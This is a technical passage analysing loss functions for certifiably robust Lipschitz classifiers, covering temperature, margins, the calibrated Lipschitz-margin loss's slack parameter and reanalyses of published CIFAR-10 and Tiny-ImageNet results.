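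At a high temperature, the two-class loss is nearly a straight line:

t · log(1 + exp(−y · f/t)) ≈ t · log 2 − y · f/2.

Every example then has a weight of about one half, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. If both classes are equally common, minimising this loss maximises the average signed margin, which Béthune and colleagues call mean certifiable robustness. The function with the highest average also solves an optimal transport problem. The difference between its average values on the two classes is their Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one class must move for their distribution to match the other's.

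Béthune and colleagues prove that such a function can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. In the six-point example, the straight line is the only 1-Lipschitz function on the interval with the highest average signed margin, up to an added constant. It misclassifies at least one point whatever constant is added.

At very low temperatures, accuracy on the training data approaches the best achievable. Among the most accurate classifiers, the signed distance to the boundary has the largest certificates, because its certified radius equals the true distance. For the six points, the average loss at t = 1 is 0.38 for the signed distance and 0.42 for the straight line. At t = 2, the straight line has the lower loss even though it is less accurate, at 0.98 compared with 1.03 for the signed distance.

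Whether t = 1 is high or low depends on the units of the input. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a good margin on CIFAR-10 is 0.3, and the loss at t = 1 is almost linear over that range. Common software uses t = 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues hold this default partly responsible for the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 256, which makes distances and achievable margins 256 times larger, so t = 1 in that experiment has the same effect as t = 1/256 on the scale from 0 to 1.

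### The hinge and HKR losses

The hinge loss, max(0, m − y · f), has a required margin m and no temperature. Béthune and colleagues compare it with the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss, which also rewards the average signed margin:

loss = −y · f + α · max(0, m − y · f).

The first term pushes every example outwards with a weight of 1. The second adds α to that weight until the example's margin reaches m. With α = 0, the loss measures only the average signed margin and leads to the robust extreme. As α grows, the loss behaves more like the hinge loss.

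This gives α a role similar to the temperature's. In the earlier example with one easy point and one error, the error weighed 1.4 times as much as the easy point at t = 1 and about 19,000 times as much at t = 0.05. In the HKR loss, the ratio is 1 + α if m is below 0.5. The transition is abrupt, though, and easy points never lose all their weight.

Béthune and colleagues trained the same 400,000-parameter architecture many times on CIFAR-10, varying the temperature in cross-entropy, the margin in the hinge loss, and α in the HKR loss, with the HKR loss's m fixed at 20 (on the pixel scale up to 256). When they plotted clean accuracy against CRA at a radius of 36 on that scale, they found a Pareto front, a curve along which no network beats another on both measures. Changing any of these three parameters moves the network along the trade-off, from high accuracy with weak certificates to low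 accuracy with strong ones.

The table lists exact figures, in percent, for a second CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a network with 1.6 million parameters, pixel values from 0 to 1 and no data augmentation. Only the temperature changes. The last column shows accuracy under an attack of size 36/255.

| Temperature t | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
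| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 56.8 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 39.5 |

The pattern matches the AOL results even though the loss here has no offset, so temperature alone can produce the trade-off. The best temperature is 1/2 for the smallest radius, 1 for the next and 2 for the largest. The absolute figures are low compared with other CIFAR-10 results, partly because the training is plain. The multi-class certificate also divides the margin by 2 instead of √2, because Béthune and colleagues bound each class's score separately.

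A higher temperature also narrows the gap between CRA and accuracy under attack. At 36/255, the gap shrinks from 22 points at t = 1/8 to 2.5 points at t = 4. The low CRA of a low-temperature network is thus partly due to a loose certificate. For example, the network at t = 1/4 has the highest accuracy under attack in the table, but a lower CRA than the network at t = 1/2.

Temperature also affects overfitting. With the full training set, the lowest temperature gives the highest clean accuracy, but with only 2% of the training images, clean accuracy is 37.8% at t = 1/8 and 38.6% at t = 1/2. A low temperature lets the network fit fine detail around individual images, which helps only if there are enough images to determine that detail. When data are scarce, a moderate increase in temperature can therefore improve both clean accuracy and CRA.

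One can also change the temperature during training. On Fashion MNIST, Béthune and colleagues trained twelve networks for 200 epochs at a fixed temperature and then gradually changed it by a factor of two over another 200 epochs. The networks moved along the front, and where they ended up seemed to depend only on the final temperature. Two networks that started at different temperatures and finished at the same one gave the same prediction on 93% of the validation images, although each was only 77% accurate.

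The same method works for segmentation. Massena and colleagues used t = 0.05 for their certified Cityscapes networks and t = 0.2 for photographs of pets and medical images of polyps. All these results rely on a hard constraint. In a softly constrained network, the weights can grow until they cancel the temperature. The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss addresses this problem.

### Certificate regularisation

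Other losses add a separate term for certification. Certificate regularisation (CR), used with a later version of the SOC networks, subtracts a multiple γ of the margin from the cross-entropy of each correctly classified example:

loss = crossentropy(F(x), y) − γ · max(0, M).

The certified radius could replace M, since the two differ only by a constant factor in a 1-Lipschitz network. A higher γ emphasizes large margins more. The term resembles the first part of the HKR loss but applies only to correct predictions.

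One drawback of that restriction is that an easy point can have more influence than an error. In the two-point example at t = 1, a γ of 0.5 raises the easy point's weight from 0.378 to 0.878, while the error's weight stays at 0.525. The easy point keeps a weight of at least 0.5 however large its margin becomes. The weight also jumps at the decision boundary, from 0.5 for a point that is barely wrong to 1.0 for one that is barely right.

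In the comparison by Prach and Lampert, a 15-layer SOC network with CR and an older 20-layer SOC network both had a clean accuracy of 76.4%, but the newer network had a higher CRA at 36/255 (63.0% vs. 61.9%). The newer network also used a different activation, so the gain cannot be attributed to CR alone.

The same comparison shows how much the loss can affect the ranking of layers. The largest AOL network had a CRA of 49.0% at 108/255, far above the 35.5% of SOC with CR, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower. With a training radius of 1/4, however, the small AOL network reached 77.4% clean accuracy and CRAs of 63.0%, 47.6% and 33.0%, compared with 76.4%, 63.0%, 48.5% and 35.5% for SOC with CR. Most of AOL's apparent advantage at large radii therefore came from its loss.

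### TRADES in GloRo

The GloRo loss that adds λ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the cross-entropy follows TRADES, a method from adversarial training. TRADES separates accuracy on clean inputs from the stability of the prediction and weights the second by λ. In GloRo, the divergence has a simple form. The extended network assigns some probability q to the class ⊥ and reduces the probabilities of all the other classes by the same factor, 1 − q. The divergence of the extended output from the original one is therefore

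−log(1 − q).

(In the opposite direction, the divergence would be infinite, because the original network gives ⊥ no probability at all.)

In the earlier example with scores of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.67, the score of ⊥ at ε = 36/255 was 0.869. This gives q = 0.26 and a divergence of 0.31. The cross-entropy on the original scores is 0.90 if the top class is correct. With λ = 1.2, the certification term contributes 0.37 to the loss. With λ = 10, the value GloRo reached at the end of training on Tiny-ImageNet, the term contributes 3.05, more than three times the cross-entropy.

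The divergence term does not depend on the true label, so on a misclassified image it rewards a larger margin for the wrong class. Only the cross-entropy term counteracts this. A very high λ can therefore make errors harder to correct, which is one reason to raise λ gradually, after the network has learned to classify.

### Separate offsets for each class

A single offset requires the same lead over every wrong class, which becomes a problem with many classes. Suppose one of 1,000 classes trails the true class by 0.3 and the other 998 wrong classes trail by 1. At t = 1, an offset of 0.2 raises the sum inside the logarithm by 0.16 through the closest wrong class and by 81 through the distant ones. Almost all of this increase comes from classes that could not overtake the true one within the required radius. A low temperature reduces this problem. At t = 0.05, the distant classes account for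 less than 0.1% of the increase.

EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, replaces the single offset with a vector that has one entry per class. According to Brau and colleagues, the offsets depend on each example's runner-up class, so the loss requires a large radius against that class. The main parameter is still a training radius ε.

### Logit annealing

The logit-annealing loss that Lai and colleagues introduced with BRONet keeps the offset and temperature of the AOL loss and adds a factor that fades out for examples with large margins:

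loss = −t · (1 − q)^β · log q,

where q is now the probability of the true class after the offset and the temperature. With β = 0, this is the AOL loss. With a higher β, the factor (1 − q)^β shrinks quickly as q approaches 1. According to Brau and colleagues, this keeps the optimiser from spending capacity on points that already have certificates to spare and leaves more for the bulk of the data.

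In the two-point example with no offset and t = 1, the misclassified point has 1.4 times the weight of the easy point when β = 0, and 6.4 times when β = 5 (0.091 against 0.014). Certificate regularisation has the opposite effect because it gives easy points a permanent extra push. A low temperature also reduces the weight of easy points, but it sharpens the transition around the offset, whereas β mainly affects examples beyond the offset.

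The new loss improved LiResNet by 1.3 points on ImageNet. That gain reflects the whole loss, including its offset and temperature, so it does not show how much the annealing factor contributes by itself.

### What each parameter does

The table shows the effect of raising each parameter while the others stay fixed. Experiments by Béthune and colleagues support the rows for the hinge margin, the temperature and α. For the other rows, the direction of the effect follows from the form of the loss, and its size depends on the network and the data.

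| Parameter | Meaning | Clean accuracy | CRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset u or hinge margin m | lead required of the true class | falls | rises at large radii, then falls if the requirement is too high |
| Temperature t | width of the transition between high and low gradient weight | falls, except with little data | rises at large radii, then falls |
| α in HKR | extra weight for examples with a margin below m | rises | falls at large radii |
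| γ in CR | reward for the margins of correct examples | falls | rises at large radii |
| λ in TRADES | weight of certification relative to classification | falls | rises at the training radius, up to a point |
| ε in EMMA | radius required against close rivals | falls | rises at large radii, up to a point |
| β in logit annealing | how quickly the loss fades for large margins | rises | rises at small radii, falls at large ones |

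## The slack parameter: derivation, numbers and what it controls

The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) of Losch and colleagues keeps the weights of a softly constrained network from cancelling the temperature. It divides the scores by the current Lipschitz bound and computes the temperature from the training radius ε and the slack parameter p, which is a probability. The user chooses both before training.

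### From the score to the loss

As before, let f be the difference between the scores of two classes, and let y be 1 or −1, depending on the true class. If K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f, the signed certified radius is

r = y · f/K

This is a distance in the input space, with a negative sign for a misclassified example.

The logistic function h(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns this distance into a probability. Writing h(z/σ) gives the curve a width σ, and a smaller σ makes it steeper. Losch and colleagues choose σ so that the curve has the value p at distance −ε and 1 − p at distance ε. The inverse of h is logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), so the two conditions are −ε = σ · logit(p) and ε = σ · logit(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

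σ = 2ε / (logit(1 − p) − logit(p)).

Since logit(1 − p) = −logit(p), this is the same as σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The last step subtracts ε from the signed radius, as a margin offset. An example with a certified radius of exactly ε then gets a probability of one half instead of 1 − p, so the loss keeps pushing it outwards. Cross-entropy on the result, plus a small penalty on the bound, gives the full objective:

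average of log(1 + exp((ε − r)/σ)) + λK².

For example, ε = 0.15 and p = 0.15 give σ = 0.15/1.735 = 0.0865. If a network has K = 72 and the score difference in favour of the true class is 14.4, then r = 0.20. Subtracting ε leaves 0.05, and dividing by σ gives 0.578, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64 and a loss of 0.45. When K is fixed at 1, the loss is the AOL loss with offset ε and temperature σ, apart from a constant factor.

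After training, ε, p and λ play no part in the certificate.

### The constant 1/σ

The loss changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as r changes, and r changes no faster than the input, so the loss composed with the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Losch and colleagues report 1/σ for their networks as the constant of the logistic function and the classifier together. Strictly, the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the output probability has a constant of at most 1/(4σ), and 1/σ is the bound for the scaled score and the loss.

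This constant depends only on ε and p, so the user knows it before training begins. The paper describes it as inversely proportional to p, but the formula

1/σ = log((1 − p)/p) / ε

makes it inversely proportional to ε and only logarithmic in p. At ε = 0.5, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the constant from 9.2 to 13.8, an increase of one half for a tenfold change in p.

### How p changes the influence of each example

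The table shows the loss for ε = 0.15 at four certified radii, where a negative radius means that the example is misclassified.

| p | σ | 1/σ | r = −0.15 | r = 0 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 46.0 | 13.81 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 30.6 | 9.19 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| 0.15 | 0.087 | 11.6 | 3.50 | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.163 |
| 0.4 | 0.370 | 2.7 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.511 |

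At r = ε, the loss is log 2 for every p. On the decision boundary it is −log p, so a higher p lowers the penalty for violations, which is why Losch and colleagues use the term "slack".

As a fraction of its maximum, 1/σ, the gradient weight is 1/(1 + exp((r − ε)/σ)), the same form as in the AOL loss. This fraction is 1 − p on the decision boundary, one half at r = ε, and p at r = 2ε. So p is the fraction of its maximum influence that an example keeps when its certified radius is twice the training radius. At p = 0.01, an example on the boundary has 99 times the influence of one at 2ε, and training concentrates on the examples that still fail. At p = 0.4, it has only 1.5 times the influence, as it would at a high temperature.

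### Slack in support vector machines

The term "slack" comes from support vector machines, where it has a different meaning. A soft-margin support vector machine minimises ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0. Each training example has its own slack variable ξ_i, the amount by which the example falls short of the required margin. The optimiser finds these values, and most may be zero.

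CLL has no such variables. The network determines each example's shortfall, max(0, ε − r). The slack parameter p is a single number for the whole dataset, and it sets how heavily the loss penalizes a shortfall. When the shortfall is much larger than σ, the loss is approximately (ε − r)/σ, so each additional unit of shortfall adds about 1/σ to the loss. In a support vector machine, p is therefore most similar to the constant C, except that a high p corresponds to a low C.

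CLL's training radius ε is the offset in the loss and also a factor in the temperature σ. Doubling ε with p unchanged doubles both and stretches the whole curve, while changing p alone changes only σ. The ratio of offset to temperature therefore depends only on p: ε/σ = log((1 − p)/p). Prach and Lampert tried five settings for the AOL loss, changing offset and temperature in proportion, so their settings correspond to one value of p and five values of ε.

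The temperature for the raw scores is σK. With σ = 0.0865, it is 6.2 when K = 72 and 61 when K = 709. The temperature scales with the bound K throughout training, so the loss always has the same width in input distance.

### More than two classes

For several classes, Losch and colleagues replace the logistic function by a softmax over calibrated scores. With K_iy as the Lipschitz bound for the difference between the scores of class i and the true class y, the calibrated scores are

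g_i = ε/σ + (f_i − f_y)/(σ · K_iy) for i ≠ y, and g_y = −ε/σ.

Each pair of classes has its own bound, as in the pairwise certificate. Adding the same number to every score does not change a softmax, so one can add ε/σ to all of them. With r_i = (f_y − f_i)/K_iy, the loss becomes

log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp((2ε − r_i)/σ)).

The smallest r_i is the certified radius of a correctly classified example.

The offset in the multiclass loss is 2ε, whereas in the two-class loss it is ε. Losch and colleagues correctly prove that their softmax reduces to a logistic function when there are two classes, but the resulting loss differs from the two-class loss. For ε = 0.15, p = 0.15 and a certified radius of 0.15, the two-class definition gives a loss of 0.69 and the multiclass definition gives 1.90. If the image experiments followed the multiclass definition as printed, a training radius of 0.15 set a target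 certified radius of 0.30 for each example, about twice the usual test radius of 36/255.

### The bound itself is free

The classification part of CLL depends on the network only through r, which does not change when the last layer is rescaled, so only the penalty λK² limits K.

Shrinking the last layer always lowers the penalty and never changes the classification term, so the objective has no exact minimum and keeps improving as K approaches zero. Training nevertheless tends to increase K. When a loss does not depend on the length of a weight vector, its gradient is perpendicular to that vector, and a perpendicular step makes the vector longer. For example, a step of 0.1 lengthens a vector of length 1 to about 1.005. The final K probably depends on where this growth and the penalty cancel out, and therefore on the learning rate and training time as well as λ.

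Losch and colleagues tested λ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹ on CIFAR-10 with 4C3F, a network of four convolutional and three fully connected layers. K rose exponentially as λ fell. CRA hardly changed for λ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ and dropped substantially on either side of that range. The paper's main text extends the safe range to 10⁻³, but the supplement describes that value as too high.

The researchers attribute the drop at high λ to the classifier becoming too simple. A small K alone cannot be the cause, because the loss divides it out, but a strong penalty could still cause the drop by outweighing the classification term in the gradients. They do not explain the drop at low λ. It may occur because the weights become so long that each optimiser step hardly changes their direction, which would make the network stop learning early.

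Dividing by K also changes which examples raise or lower the bound. In CLL, unlike in Lipschitz-margin training, a larger K at fixed scores raises the loss only for correctly classified examples. It lowers the loss for misclassified examples, because their r is negative and a larger K moves it closer to zero.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Losch and colleagues needed an additional schedule. They divided the scores by β · K instead of K and raised β from 0.01 to 1, with β passing 0.5 after about 7% of training. The scores therefore start 100 times larger relative to σ. This may help because the product bound of an untrained network is loose, which makes f/K tiny compared with σ at first and gives all classes almost equal probability. CLL did not need the gradual increase in ε that GloRo uses.

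### The published constants mostly fit p/2

Losch and colleagues list ε, p and the constant for ten of their trained networks, so the formula for 1/σ can be checked against their results. At ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 9.2, but they report 10.6. Replacing p with p/2 gives 10.6. The next table repeats this calculation for all ten networks. The digits in names such as 8C2F are the numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers.

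| Dataset | Network | ε | p | 1/σ with p | 1/σ with p/2 | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8C2F | 0.5 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8C2F | 1.0 | 0.025 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SOC, 20 layers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4C3F and 6C2F | 0.15 | 0.15 | 11.6 | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC, 20 layers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
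| CIFAR-10 | CPL, 85 layers | 0.25 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, 85 layers | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL, 85 layers | 1.0 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, 85 layers | 1.0 | 0.003 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Eight of the ten networks fit p/2. The other two, 4C3F and 6C2F on CIFAR-10, fit the printed value of p, which is equivalent to fitting p/2 if the true setting was p = 0.3.

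The range of p also suggests that the formula should use p/2. At p = 0.5 the printed formula divides by zero, and above that σ is negative, so the loss would reward misclassification. Yet Losch and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 for values up to 0.8. With p/2 the formula works for every p below 1, and p = 0.8 gives a width of 0.37 at ε = 0.15.

A natural reading of p/2 is that p is the total probability outside the interval from −ε to ε, with half in each tail of the logistic distribution. Arithmetic on the published tables supports p/2 but doesn't confirm what the software computed. For small p, replacing p with p/2 adds about 0.69/ε to the constant, so anyone using the printed formula to reproduce the results would need to enter 0.005 where the paper lists 0.01. The error is larger for high values of p. For the 20-layer SOC network on Tiny-ImageNet, the printed formula would make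 the curve twice as wide as the reported constant implies.

### Varying p and the offset on CIFAR-10

Losch and colleagues trained the 4C3F network with values of p from 0.01 to 0.8. As p increased, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while CRA rose to a peak of 61.9% at p = 0.4 and then declined. With ε = 0.15, the p/2 formula gives a constant 1/σ that falls from 35.3 to 2.7 over this range and is 9.2 at the CRA peak.

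Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the temperature in 1-Lipschitz networks. The gain at the peak is small, though. With the default setting, nine runs from different random seeds gave CRAs between 61.2% and 61.7%, averaging 61.4%. The listed default is p = 0.15, but the reported constant would put it at 0.3 on the p/2 scale, which is already close to the peak.

The offset can also vary independently of the width. Losch and colleagues replaced ε in the offset with a separate number δ, left σ unchanged, and tried eleven values of δ from 0.1 to 0.3. Clean accuracy fell steadily as δ grew. At δ = 0.2, CRA was 62.0%, 0.6 points above the default, and clean accuracy was 76.2%. They report a clean accuracy loss of 1.4 points, from 77.6%, but the nine runs in their supplement average 77.3%, which would make the loss 1.1 points.

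Raising the offset and raising p led to almost the same best CRA, 62.0% and 61.9% respectively. Both changes let examples that already have a certificate keep more influence. Raising the offset moves the point at which their influence fades, and raising p makes it fade more slowly.

### Why temperature does nothing in GloRo

Losch and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary temperature would give the same control in GloRo. They multiplied all of GloRo's scores by a factor s = 1/t before the softmax and trained networks with different values of s. The Lipschitz constant of the scaled scores did not change, and the accuracies changed little or not at all.

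This is because GloRo's weights are free to change scale. All of GloRo's scores, including the score of the class ⊥, scale with the last layer. If the temperature s doubles, halving that layer's weights and biases keeps the inputs to the softmax the same. On CIFAR-10, the 4C3F network trained with GloRo has a constant of 7.4 at s = 1. At s = 2, a network with a constant of 3.7 would have the same predictions, certified radii and loss. Temperature can change the path of the optimisation, but not the set of solutions or their ranking.

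Lipschitz-margin training makes the connection with CLL explicit. With two classes and K as the bound for the score difference, its loss is

log(1 + exp(K · (ε − r))).

This is CLL's classification term with 1/K in place of σ. The optimiser sets K, whereas the user sets σ in CLL.

The optimiser's choice of K depends on how many examples have radii below the training radius ε. For three examples with fixed signed radii of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, and ε = 36/255, the total loss is lowest at K ≈ 0.8, which corresponds to a width of about 1.2. Two of the three examples fall short, and a small K reduces the loss from their shortfall. If all three radii were above ε, the loss would keep falling as K grew, and the curve would become ever steeper. With a loss of this kind, the optimiser therefore sets the slack during training. The same is true of GloRo, and adding an external temperature does not prevent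 it.

Losch and colleagues state the result more broadly, claiming that temperature has no slack effect without calibration. This is too broad for hard constraints, where the weights cannot compensate and Béthune and colleagues found that temperature alone can produce the trade-off.

### Two dials or nearly one

CLL has two parameters that the user must choose, ε and p. If both act mainly through σ, tuning them separately is mostly wasted effort. Losch and colleagues trained the 8C2F network on Tiny-ImageNet with 25 combinations, five values of each parameter, which allows comparisons between settings with similar constants but different ε and p.

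At ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the constant is 7.4. At ε = 1.0 and p = 0.001, it is 7.6. The training radius differs by a factor of two and p by a factor of 50, but the results are almost the same. Clean accuracy is 37.1% and 37.2%, CRA at 36/255 is 25.7% and 25.9%, and CRA at 108/255 is 12.0% in both cases.

The next table extends the comparison to ten settings with a training radius of at least 0.5, sorted by the reported constant. Accuracies are in percent.

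| 1/σ | ε | p | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 32.1 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| 4.9 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 34.5 | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 36.4 | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 37.1 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 37.2 | 25.9 | 12.0 |
| 8.0 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 37.5 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| 10.1 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 11.1 |
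| 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 39.7 | 25.9 | 10.7 |
| 15.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 9.4 |

Clean accuracy rises at every step down the table and CRA at 108/255 never rises, even though ε and p go up and down. Within this range, the constant alone predicts the results well, so ε and p act almost as a single parameter.

The agreement does not hold at smaller training radii. The following pairs have constants of similar size, but their results differ, mainly at the largest test radius. The last column gives the relative influence on training of an example with certified radius 108/255, calculated from the multiclass loss with p/2 and only the closest rival class.

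| 1/σ | ε | p | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 108/255 | Influence at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 42.0 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 0.75 |
| 15.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 1.00 |
| 24.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| 30.4 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 43.9 | 21.7 | 5.8 | 0.91 |

In each pair, the second setting has lower clean accuracy and higher CRA at 108/255, the opposite of what we would expect if only the constant mattered. In the lower pair, clean accuracy and CRA at 36/255 are nearly equal, but CRA at 108/255 is 1.6 points higher for the setting with the larger training radius, a relative increase of over a third.

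The form of the loss accounts for both results. When 2ε is well above the radii that the network can reach, the sum in log(1 + Σ exp((2ε − r_i)/σ)) is much larger than 1, and the loss is approximately

2ε/σ + log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−r_i/σ).

The offset now adds the same constant to every example and has no effect on the gradient, so only σ remains. For the settings with constants of 7.4 and 7.6, the influence at 108/255 is 0.99 and 1.00, so the twofold difference in their offsets doesn't matter. At ε = 0.15, the offset of 0.30 lies below 108/255 = 0.424. An example with a radius of 0.424 has almost no influence, and training does little to produce more examples like it.

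A user who cares about large radii can choose a large ε and tune only p. With a small ε, both parameters matter, because ε determines how far the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

Losch and colleagues conclude more optimistically from the grid that a larger ε with a smaller p can improve every measure at once. In their example, moving from ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05 to ε = 0.75 and p = 0.005 raises clean accuracy by 0.4 points and CRA at 36/255 by 0.3 points, and leaves CRA at 108/255 unchanged. But the grid has only one random seed per setting. For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, nine seeds gave CRAs at 36/255 from 25.5% to 26.3%, a range more than twice the claimed gain. The supplement also lists two values for the same setting and seed, 25.9% in the grid and 25.5% among the nine runs. The trends in clean accuracy and in CRA at 108/255 are much larger than the variation among the nine runs, which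 stayed within 0.4 and 0.3 points on those measures.

In the nine-seed runs of CLL, the standard deviation of CRA was at most 0.7 points for any network and test radius. Other certified networks can vary far more across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst.

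## Does a small Lipschitz constant make a classifier too smooth?

Losch and colleagues argue that earlier methods lose both clean and certified accuracy because their Lipschitz constants are too small, which makes the decision boundary too smooth to follow the shape of the classes. They therefore present slack control as more than a way to trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

The argument starts from complexity bounds. These grow with the Lipschitz constant K, so a network with a small K is less able to fit the data. Common margin losses push K down, which makes the classifier underfit. Reducing the slack allows a larger K and a better fit. If this is right, it also counts against hard constraints, which fix K at 1.

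### The two-moons experiment

The clearest evidence is an experiment on two moons, a dataset of 2D points forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Losch and colleagues generated 2,000 training points with a gap of 0.3 between the classes, so a good boundary can give every point a certified radius of 0.15. They trained seven-layer fully connected networks with MaxMin activations.

With GloRo's loss and a training radius of 0.15, some points remained misclassified or uncertified. At larger training radii, the boundary became almost a straight line. With CLL and p = 10⁻¹², CRA was 100% at 0.15 and declined only slowly when the researchers increased the training radius. (They lowered p gradually from 10⁻³, which made training converge faster.)

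They also varied p at a training radius of 0.15. The constants in the table use p/2 in the formula for 1/σ.

| p | 1/σ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | nearly piecewise-linear boundary |
| 0.25 | 13 | points remain inside the margin, much as with GloRo |
| 0.0001 | 66 | almost perfect CRA |
| 10⁻¹² | 189 | 100% CRA |

For comparison with a hard constraint, they trained SOC networks with 3, 7 or 25 layers and a certificate regularisation weight γ of 0, 0.3 or 1. None of the nine had a CRA above 90%, and all their decision boundaries were too smooth to fit the crescents. The Lipschitz constant of the network and loss together was only 2.0.

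### A 1-Lipschitz function that fits the crescents

The failure of the SOC networks does not come from the limit K = 1. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest point of class A and class B, and let

f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2.

Moving x by some distance changes d_A and d_B by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At any point in class A, d_A is 0 and d_B is at least 0.3, so f is at least 0.15. At any point in class B, f is at most −0.15, so f has 100% CRA at radius 0.15. Dividing the successful CLL network by its Lipschitz bound would give another 1-Lipschitz solution with the same boundary and certified radii.

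The temperature is a better explanation. The last layer of the SOC networks has rows of length 1, so the score difference between two classes can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2. The reported constant for the network and loss together is also 2.0, which implies a temperature of 1. The nine runs varied depth and γ, but not the temperature. Raising γ rewards large margins more strongly, which tends to make the boundary even smoother.

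The six points on a line from the discussion of temperature show the effect if they are 0.3 apart, like the closest points of the two crescents, and the score difference is twice the signed distance, as in the SOC networks. At t = 1, the average loss is 0.483 for the boundary that classifies all six points correctly and 0.466 for the straight line that misclassifies two. At t = 0.05, the losses are 0.002 and 2.0. Both functions satisfy the same Lipschitz constraint, but the accurate one has the lower loss only at the lower temperature.

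GloRo has no hard constraint, so training could raise K and lower the effective temperature. The similar but simpler two-class loss of Lipschitz-margin training suggests why this may not happen. For the same six points and ε = 0.15, the straight line has its lowest loss, 0.575, at K ≈ 2.5. Switching to the accurate boundary at that K would raise the loss to 0.590. The accurate boundary reaches a loss of 0.463 at K = 20, but the optimiser has to change the boundary and K together to get there. Points that fall short of the margin keep K small, and when K is small, a smooth boundary that leaves those points uncertified has the lower loss.

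This partly supports the claim that margin losses lower K, but they do so only while enough training points fall short of the required radius. No classifier can certify every point on two moons at training radii above 0.15, which is consistent with the nearly straight boundaries GloRo produced there.

### What the complexity bound implies

Losch and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Bartlett and Mendelson for the link between K and complexity. It bounds the Gaussian complexity of a two-layer network in terms of the product of its weight norms and the Lipschitz constant of its activation. Gaussian complexity measures how closely the functions in a class can match random numbers assigned to the training inputs.

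The theorem gives only an upper bound on complexity, as Losch and colleagues acknowledge, so a larger K allows greater complexity but doesn't guarantee it. A small K does imply low complexity, but only for the scores. Dividing every score by 100 divides the Gaussian complexity by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. To conclude that a classifier underfits, one would have to compare its complexity with the margins it needs. Losch and colleagues rely on their experiments for what the bound doesn't establish.

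A classifier with K = 1 can still fit its training data closely. Béthune and colleagues assigned random labels to the images of CIFAR-100 and trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on those labels. The labels were unrelated to the images' content, so the network had to memorise them, which requires a far more irregular boundary than useful classification does. We can't infer anything about certified radii from this result.

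They add that 1-Lipschitz networks also seem inexpressive because their cross-entropy cannot reach zero. On a bounded input space, the margins of these networks are bounded, so some loss remains even when the network classifies every training example correctly. A high training loss is therefore not evidence that a 1-Lipschitz network underfits in the sense of making wrong predictions.

### The constant of network and loss together

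Losch and colleagues reply to the rescaling objection by arguing that what matters is the Lipschitz constant of the network and the loss together. In CLL this constant is 1/σ, and rescaling the scores does not change it.

Their CIFAR-10 results support this focus. Two of the networks have the same reported 1/σ of 11.6, but their largest pairwise constants, K, are 72 and 709. Their CRAs at 36/255 are 61.4% and 61.3%, so the tenfold difference in K had almost no effect, although the networks also differ in architecture.

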